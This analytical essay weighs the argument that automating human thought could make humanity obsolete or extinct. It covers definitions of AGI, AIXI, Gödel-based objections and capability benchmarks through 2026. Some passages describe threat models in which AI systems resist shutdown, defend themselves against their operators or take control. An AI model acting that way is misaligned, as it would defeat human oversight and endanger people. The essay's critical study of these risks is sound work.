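# The argument that automating human thought would threaten humanity's existence

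## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument that automating human thought would threaten humanity's existence is roughly that if machines could do all the thinking people now do, humans would lose their usefulness, their control over events, or both, and might not survive the loss. Such machines are called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning they could do the full range of human cognitive work, including learning new kinds of it. Some people trying to build AGI share the worry. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) notes with some exasperation, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

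Versions of the argument differ, but most of them fit a chain of five steps:

1. Human thought is a process that a machine can carry out.
2. The route to such a machine is simpler than most people expect.
3. Automated thinking can do AI research too, so AI systems help to build better AI systems.
4. Machines that think better and more cheaply than humans displace them or overpower them.
5. Nobody can undo the result.

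The conclusion depends on steps 1, 4 and 5. If machines cannot do the work, the later steps do not happen. If they can, but people keep a secure place alongside them or can switch them off and start again, the outcome might be bad but not permanent.

The conclusion does not depend on step 2. If step 2 is false and AGI takes another century of hard science, machines would still displace people a century from now. Step 2 affects how much warning people get, how many groups could build such a machine, and whether a government could stop them. Good evidence for step 2 is therefore not by itself evidence of danger.

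It is harder to say whether the argument needs step 3, which mostly affects speed. If human engineers working alone could get no further than machines about as good as people, the argument would need step 3 to reach machines that are clearly better. But it might be enough for the machines to be cheaper than people, and then the argument wouldn't need step 3.

### Tivy's version

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (Tivy, 2023) covers all five steps in a single essay. Wolf Tivy is an editor at Palladium Magazine, not an AI researcher, though he writes that he has followed the subject since 2011.

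Tivy starts by conjecturing that general intelligence is a mechanism that science and engineering can master, as they mastered flight. Many formal definitions of intelligence are uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry them out exactly, but Tivy replies that human intelligence is approximate too, and an algorithm only has to beat people. He then argues that the engineering is nearly ready, since robots and a software industry already exist and, by some estimates, a human brain's worth of computation is available off the shelf. Given AGI, companies would build mines and factories that run without human labour, that industry would improve its own designs, and humans would lose the niche they now occupy. People might still be safe if the machines wanted what is good for them, or if people kept enough power to compel the machines, but Tivy expects both protections to fail. Engineers normally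 make things safe by switching off whatever fails and trying again, which they cannot do with a machine that is cleverer than they are and defends itself. He also thinks a class that cannot enforce its position eventually loses it. He concludes that humankind would become obsolete and probably go extinct.

Tivy is cautious about step 2. In August 2023 he thought the key ideas of AGI were still missing. He wrote that somebody in a basement might publish a working design tomorrow, or the field might stagnate for another twenty years, and he thought discussions of timelines had little basis. He is more confident about steps 1 and 4. He thinks the outcome depends on the balance of capabilities between humans and machines, and that it could play out slowly or quickly.

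Tivy's definition of AGI is somewhat suspect, though, because it includes a good part of step 4. He means a system that forms its own view of the world, plans how to reach its own goals, acts without a human in the loop and can defend itself against people who try to shut it down. He could answer that anything able to plan as well as a human can also plan against opponents. That seems right, but a system able to resist shutdown isn't necessarily disposed to do so.

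He also overstates his case when he calls the bad outcome unavoidable "under any reasonable set of assumptions" once people deploy advanced AGI. Shortly afterwards, he concedes that the scenario depends on unknown advances and that speculation can always miss some crucial consideration. The first claim can be read as conditional on AGI arriving, which would make the two consistent, but the concession about missed considerations applies to what happens after AGI as much as to whether it arrives.

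### Where the argument comes from

Nearly all the parts of the argument are older than the technology. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. This is step 1, which Tivy adopts as the central conjecture of the field. The proposal also contains early forms of steps 2 and 3. McCarthy and colleagues listed self-improvement among their topics, and they thought the main obstacle was less a lack of machine capacity than people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing computers. They hoped to make a significant advance on one or more of their problems in a single summer, and they did not discuss danger.

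In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would surpass human powers before long and take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes these lines in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk.

The statistician Irving John Good added a feedback loop to the argument by arguing that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, though readers often remember Good as a prophet of doom. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

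Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He considered physical extinction possible. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work along the way, and he thought laws against it would be futile because the competitive advantage of each advance would tempt somebody else to pursue it.

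The dates forecast in this literature have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. A missed date is evidence against the forecaster's version of step 2, but it has little bearing on whether steps 1, 4 and 5 are true.

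### What the terms mean

Authors set the bar for AGI at very different heights. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set it at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, gave each a tenth of the total, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The profile was jagged: GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. (Tivy had picked out much the same gap two years earlier, when he wrote that no program could report what it had learned from direct experience over the past week.)

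The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to prevent AGI, uses a much stricter definition. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines full AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and also acquires new skills. He acknowledges that no single human meets that standard. He treats AGI as a combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy, where autonomy means acting with little outside direction.

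The consequences of reaching the bar depend on which bar is chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation, so a machine scoring 100% might leave most jobs unautomated, and one scoring well below that might automate a great many. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic one was inconclusive because evidence that machines were replacing labour was lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact results are provisional. The economic question of whether machines are replacing labour is the closest of these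 to step 4.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to all human-level definitions because human cognition is not meaningfully general. That may be true, but it does not affect the argument, which holds that humans are in danger if machines can do what humans do, whether or not those abilities are general in an absolute sense.

Superintelligence is a machine much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Vinge distinguished a human-like mind that runs much faster from one that is qualitatively better, and doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce a human insight. The difference between AGI and superintelligence may be small in practice. Aguirre points out that a machine as good as a human expert would not tire, could run faster on more hardware, and could be copied along with everything it had learned.

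Today's leading AI systems grew out of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, score each prediction, and adjust the numbers to improve the score. Then they train it further with rewards for good answers and completed tasks. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre put the training compute of the main commercial models at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP as of March 2025. If everybody on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

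Developers shape these systems by scoring them rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell what a system will pursue by reading its code. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Aguirre divides it into working out what people want, getting the system to act on it reliably, and getting the system to care about it rather than merely act as if it did. Alignment would do more to address Turing's worry about machines taking control than the worry about humans becoming useless, because a perfectly obedient machine can still do its owner's work more cheaply than a person can.

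An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Calling that loss of power a catastrophe is a value judgement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps out an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that includes, as a separate premise, the claim that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept that machines will permanently take control but deny that this would be a catastrophe if people lived well under them.

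Some AI catastrophes also fall outside the chain. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sorts the usual extinction scenarios into two groups. The first is accidents and misuse, such as AI-assisted design of lethal pathogens, and the second is AI systems that pursue goals against human interests. Misuse can kill people without any machine taking over human thought. The economic displacement Tivy describes fits neither group well, since it could happen without an accident or a rebellion by AI.

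### Three senses of "simple"

Step 2 is slippery because people use "simple" for three different claims and move between them without noticing.

A route to AGI can be short to write down. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Tivy mentions among the attempts to formalise intelligence. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, keeps those that match everything it has seen, and takes the action that the remaining programs together predict will bring the most reward. The definition takes only a few lines, but no computer can run it.

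A route can also lead to a system that takes little computation to run. Tivy's claim about a brain's worth of off-the-shelf computation is of this kind. The original GPT-4 illustrates the quantities, although it was not AGI by any demanding standard. Aguirre estimates that it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at the pace of human thought. The computation used to train it once would therefore run a copy at that pace for about two hundred years. The ratio is different for later models that work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Aguirre roughly estimates that one of them, OpenAI's o3, uses about 10²⁰ FLOP per second of human solving time on puzzles that take a competent person 10 to 100 seconds. This is around thirty thousand times the GPT-4 figure.

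Finally, AGI can be only a few discoveries away. Tivy's scenario of an inventor in a basement depends on this, and probably also on the machine being cheap. But even a few discoveries can take a long time. By Tivy's account, the recent wave of deep learning came from running training methods from the late 1980s on graphics processors. That looks like one step in hindsight, but neural networks mostly stagnated in the decades between.

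Vinge thought that devising the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. AGI would then be hard to discover but easy to run once discovered. People might get little warning, because the last missing idea would work on computers they already own.

Aguirre proposes to prevent AGI through legal caps on computation, which governments could enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. His plan can work even if the recipe for AGI is short and widely known, as long as following it takes a vast number of those chips. It fails if AGI turns out to need little computation to train and run.

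## Can human thought be automated?

The simplest reason to think a machine could do all human thinking is that a physical system, the brain, already does it. Brains are made of matter that follows the same physical laws as everything else. If a computer could reproduce how a brain turns what it senses and remembers into what it does, it could do the work of thinking, even if this would be an impractical way to build such a machine. The machine wouldn't have to be conscious, because step 4 of the argument, in which machines displace or overpower people, depends on what machines can do. The philosopher John Searle held that a program doesn't understand anything just by running, much as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Even if he is right, a program that simulates an accountant does produce accounts.

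Critics reject different steps in this reasoning. Klainerman denies that thought is wholly physical. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that it is physical but that it relies on physics no computer can reproduce. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that thinking may be computation, but claim to have proved that nobody could get a machine to learn it from data in a practical amount of time.

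### How AIXI works

Proponents also argue that general intelligence can't be hopelessly mysterious, because mathematicians can define it. Their standard example is again AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, a number that measures how well it is doing. At step *k* it chooses:

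$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- *q* is a program that might be generating everything the agent experiences, and *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits *q* only if it responds to the agent's actions with exactly the right observations and rewards. These include everything the agent has received so far, plus one imagined future up to the final step *m*.
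- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) halves with every extra bit, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. This builds in a preference for simple explanations.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each sum runs over what the world might do next, weighted by how likely the surviving programs make it, and each maximum picks the best action at that later point. The "arg max" at the front returns the action to take now.

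No computer can evaluate this, because the last sum requires knowing which programs ever produce the required output. Some run forever without producing it, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. A computer could gradually raise its estimate of the sum by running more programs for longer, but it could not calculate how far the estimate remained below the true value.

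Hutter therefore defined a bounded version that considers only programs up to a chosen length and stops each one after a chosen time. A computer can run that in principle, but the work doubles with every extra bit of length. The number of possible programs up to 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, has more than 300 digits. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built a much cruder approximation that considered only a narrow family of predictors and sampled possible futures instead of checking them all. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

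Tivy replies that an algorithm only has to outperform people, which assumes that practical approximations exist. He expects they do, since the famous uncomputable problems are hard partly because they require a strictly correct answer. This is a little hasty, because dropping that requirement makes a problem computable but may still leave it needing too much computation. Hutter's bounded version is computable and still hopelessly impractical. The human brain is better evidence that a practical approximation exists, since it works without checking every possible program.

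AIXI is also a less settled definition of intelligence than it looks, because its behaviour depends heavily on the choice of universal computer *U*, as Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015. With some choices, the agent starts out assigning a probability near 1 to permanently losing its rewards if it departs from some arbitrary routine, so it never departs from the routine and never gets evidence to the contrary. AIXI therefore shows that someone can write down a precise target for general intelligence, though perhaps not the only one or the right one.

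### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match a human mind, and Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It goes like this:

1. A machine that produces mathematical truths follows fixed rules, so some formal system *F*, a set of axioms and rules of proof, describes what it can prove.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if *F* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence *G* that in effect states "*F* cannot prove this sentence". *F* cannot prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.
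3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine cannot. The same goes for any machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that step 3 claims too much. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* *F* is consistent then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional too. To assert *G* itself, the mathematician must also know that *F* is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for a small textbook system. But a system that captured everything a particular mathematician would ever accept would be enormously complicated, and it isn't clear that anyone could tell by inspecting it that it contains no contradiction. It might well contain one. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, believed his own axioms for arithmetic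 were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

Penrose offered a more elaborate version in 1994, in which the mathematician supposes that she is *F* and derives a contradiction from the soundness of her own thinking. The philosopher David Chalmers answered that the contradiction comes from assuming that one can know one's own reasoning to be sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

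Even a successful Gödel argument would weaken step 1 only a little. A machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as language models do, isn't restricted to the theorems of one consistent system. If the brain uses unknown physics, as Penrose proposes, engineers might eventually build devices that use it too.

Klainerman cites a related result from 1936, when Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. He notes that a program can still search through all possible proofs and will find one if it exists, but if none exists, the search may never end. AI can speed up the search but cannot remove the limit. The limit would count against automating mathematicians only if mathematicians escaped it themselves, and nobody has shown that they do.

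### Is learning to think from data intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) analyses a task closer to what AI companies do. It imagines an engineer working under ideal conditions, with as many error-free examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, and any learning method she can think of. She has to produce a program of limited size that behaves as a human might at least slightly more often than chance. The paper concludes that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computation would be enough.

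The proof is by reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that researchers believe to be hard. The hard problem is to tell, from a supply of examples, whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Suppose someone gives those examples to a fast learning method as if they were human behaviour. The method will return a program that beats chance if a short predictor exists, and will fail otherwise. A fast learner would therefore solve the hard problem quickly, and with it a large class of problems (known as NP). Most computer scientists believe these problems have no fast general solution, though this is unproven.

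Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in the proof. The reduction works only if the examples may follow any pattern, including patterns constructed to be hard to learn. Human behaviour follows a particular pattern, and the proof does not show that this pattern is hard to learn. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to a repair. "Human-like" would have to be defined precisely enough to prove things about it, and the proof would have to account for the biases of particular learning systems, which make some patterns far easier to learn than others.

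This reply seems right. If "handwriting" could mean any set of examples at all, the same reasoning would appear to show that machines can't learn to read handwriting, yet they have done so for decades. The theorem rules out only a method that learns every pattern quickly. Human behaviour could still turn out to be one of the hard cases, but we would have to try to find out.

### Klainerman on what machines leave out

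Klainerman's objection is harder to test, because he disputes what thinking consists of. He thinks the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts and deciding which questions matter, and that mathematicians prove theorems to confirm what they have found. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations, with Évariste Galois, who explained why through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. On his account, even if a machine proved every famous conjecture, people would still have to do the most important mathematical work.

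Klainerman gives several reasons for thinking the rest of human thought will resist automation. Language models learn from texts, which record ideas that have been put into words but not the thinking that produced them. Albert Einstein reported that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Human thinking also draws on hunger, pain, fear and desire, which cameras and mechanical limbs don't give a machine. Klainerman also doubts that the mind can be fully explained in physical terms. He compares the brain to a radio, which stops playing music when it is damaged even though the music originates elsewhere.

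As Klainerman intends, the radio analogy shows that a physical explanation of the mind could be incomplete, but it isn't evidence that such an explanation is incomplete. The point about bodies might well explain why a machine would never share human concerns, but it doesn't show that a machine needs to have been hungry to design a factory or plan a military campaign, which are the abilities that matter for the danger.

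Klainerman's point about the missing record of thought is more interesting, since it would explain a real weakness in a system that only imitated text. But developers now also train models on the results of their own attempts at problems, as he acknowledges in a footnote, and a model trained this way can find methods that nobody wrote down. This training requires a way to score the attempts. A proof can be checked, but the value of a new concept may take decades to emerge. This is a reason to expect slower progress on concepts than on proofs, but not to expect no progress, and Klainerman himself mostly makes claims about the foreseeable future. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at definitions and conjectures, a prediction Klainerman calls irresponsible.

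In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Roitblat distinguished well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a known set of moves, from problems that need an insight. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement. The insight is that each domino covers one black and one red square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The same reasoning works for boards of any even size. Roitblat argued that current models could repeat published insights but couldn't solve insight problems for which nobody knew the answer. He also warned that passing a test doesn't reveal how the system passed it.

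### What the measurements show in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces the most widely cited measure of how much work a machine can do. It gives skilled people a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

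Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A horizon of twelve hours therefore means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person twelve hours, however long the model takes.

By this measure, GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 about 3 hours in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The last figure is uncertain, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's confidence interval for the model was 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR described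 measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't mean equal increases in task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Some of the early growth in horizons therefore overstated progress in ability, but correcting for this barely changes the growth since models' horizons passed half an hour.

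Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that AI agents could *reliably* complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Their evidence predates Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as the report, but such a large gap in task length is probably due more to the stricter standard of reliability.

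On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The updated test suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend of doubling about every four months.

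Within about a year, AI models went from solving almost none of two other tests to solving almost all of them. One, FrontierMath Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection and issued a corrected Tier 4 of 43 problems in June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models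 and checked by people.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether a system can cope with something new. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that passes the game to a model and returns its moves. The model scored 99.9% on a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game.

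The standard score is the right one for comparing models. For step 1 the higher score matters too, because an automated thinker can include any software its makers choose. But OpenAI's engineers designed the software used to get the higher score, so Roitblat would say they did part of the thinking. It is hard to tell from the score how much of it they did.

### Mathematics written by a machine

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique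 Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

The results have been only partly verified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports from OpenAI's repository that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one of the 30 formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*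 (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, with some errors that may be serious. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

Lean can accept the translation of a proof even when the original is false. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 and asked for a Lean version. The false proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof, so a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have trusted the false one. The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September solution of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe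 the motion of fluids. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it.

This matters less for the question of whether machines can do mathematics than for mathematicians who want to read the proofs. If the Lean version states the right theorem, a machine has still proved it, even if its written explanation is faulty. Even if every result without a Lean version turned out to be wrong, the rest would include a good deal of research nobody had done before. That looks like strong evidence against Roitblat's claim that models can't solve problems whose answers people don't already know.

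It is weaker evidence against Klainerman. Scientific American describes one result from Astra whose key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", but the magazine credits the model with superhuman patience in assembling pieces rather than a profound leap. People also do a lot of mathematics by combining other people's ideas. Klainerman also points out that the Navier–Stokes solution concerns fluids driven by a specially designed external force. The official prize rules permit this, but he thinks it teaches little about real fluids.

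So far these systems have mostly settled questions rather than founded new fields, but there are hints that they can do more. OpenAI states in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points has already inspired further work. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions answered in October were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model posed those questions itself, according to Infobae. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, choosing questions is no longer purely human work, though choosing important ones may still be.

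### Thinking that the tests leave out

Nearly all these results come from tasks that somebody has already defined and a computer can mark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. A computer could score all of them, which left little room for value judgements. None involved working with or competing against others, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether machines will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since plenty of paid work consists of fairly well-defined tasks. But a test of this kind can't show whether a machine would notice that it was doing the wrong task.

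When evaluators do test judgement, the models look much weaker. For METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. METR and Epoch are small organisations judging work in their own specialities, so their standards may be unusually demanding. Still, they tested the same generation of systems that had recently solved nearly all of FrontierMath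 and ARC-AGI-3.

Short tests are also poor measures of learning over months in a job, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero. After a year in an organisation, a person knows which colleagues to trust and which plans have already failed. The ARC-AGI-3 games require learning from experience, but only within a game.

None of this is evidence that machines are incapable of judgement in principle. Developers have improved models fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because they can then reward correct attempts millions of times. Nobody has an equally easy way to reward a good choice of research direction. If that fully explains the gap, better ways of scoring judgement would gradually close it, but if Klainerman is right, the gap will remain however good the scoring becomes.

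## The case from the brain that the route is simple

The brain shows that a physical system can think. Some writers believe it also shows that the recipe for such a system is fairly simple, which is step 2 of the argument. A human brain grows from a genome that would nearly fit on a music CD, uses about 20 watts, and takes a couple of decades to learn what an adult knows. If engineers worked out how the brain learns, they might need only a modest amount of code and hardware to build a machine that learns as well as the brain does.

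Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet and that LLMs lack. He thinks AI companies make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects somebody to find the algorithm in perhaps 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. He thinks a small group could build superintelligence soon afterwards.

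Byrnes's evidence that the algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are toys. A correct and complete theory would let engineers write a program that sees, talks, reasons and invents, since the cortex does all of these. Byrnes infers from the absence of such a program that something important is left to discover. He adds that the same brain design served people on the African savannah and later, unchanged, produced science and rockets, so it can't be just a collection of tricks for hunting and gathering.

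It is fairly easy to accept that human brains learn in a very general way, but much less clear that the algorithm behind this learning is compact, or that LLMs don't already use something like it.

Byrnes has since written, in a comment under the original post, that he stands by it. In February 2026 he published *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which starts from estimates that the computation needed to train an LLM to a given standard halves every six to eight months. Some of his critics infer that AI advances through many small improvements, and that a brain-like algorithm would too. Byrnes thinks this account of LLMs is somewhat misleading, and that to the extent it is true, it is because LLMs depend on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like system would not.

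### What fits in a genome

The genome is the best evidence that the brain's design is compact. It is a string of about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each one is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

$$3.1\times10^{9}\ \text{base pairs}\times 2\ \text{bits}=6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx 775\ \text{megabytes}$$

A brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. Storing a single bit about each one, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take far more space:

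$$10^{14}\ \text{synapses}\times 1\ \text{bit}=10^{14}\ \text{bits}\approx 12.5\ \text{terabytes}$$

Storing even one bit per synapse would take about 16,000 times as much space as the genome has, and one bit is too little to record where a synapse leads. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a full list of connections would take hundreds of terabytes. The genome therefore can't contain a wiring diagram. Most of the wiring must either grow from rules that apply to many neurons at once or come from learning.

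Byrnes notes that the genome's 25,000 or so genes have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain, down to the hair follicles, and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ by about 35 million single-letter changes, roughly 1% of their letters, and most of these changes probably do nothing. In 2010, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain's share of the genome would compress to about 25 megabytes, which he compared to a million lines of code.

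But even 25 megabytes can hold a lot of ideas. The full 775 megabytes would hold the text of about 1,500 novels. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to figure out, and pointed out that the genome could easily hold them all. The genome calculation rules out a design that takes terabytes to write down, but a much shorter design could still take researchers a century to understand.

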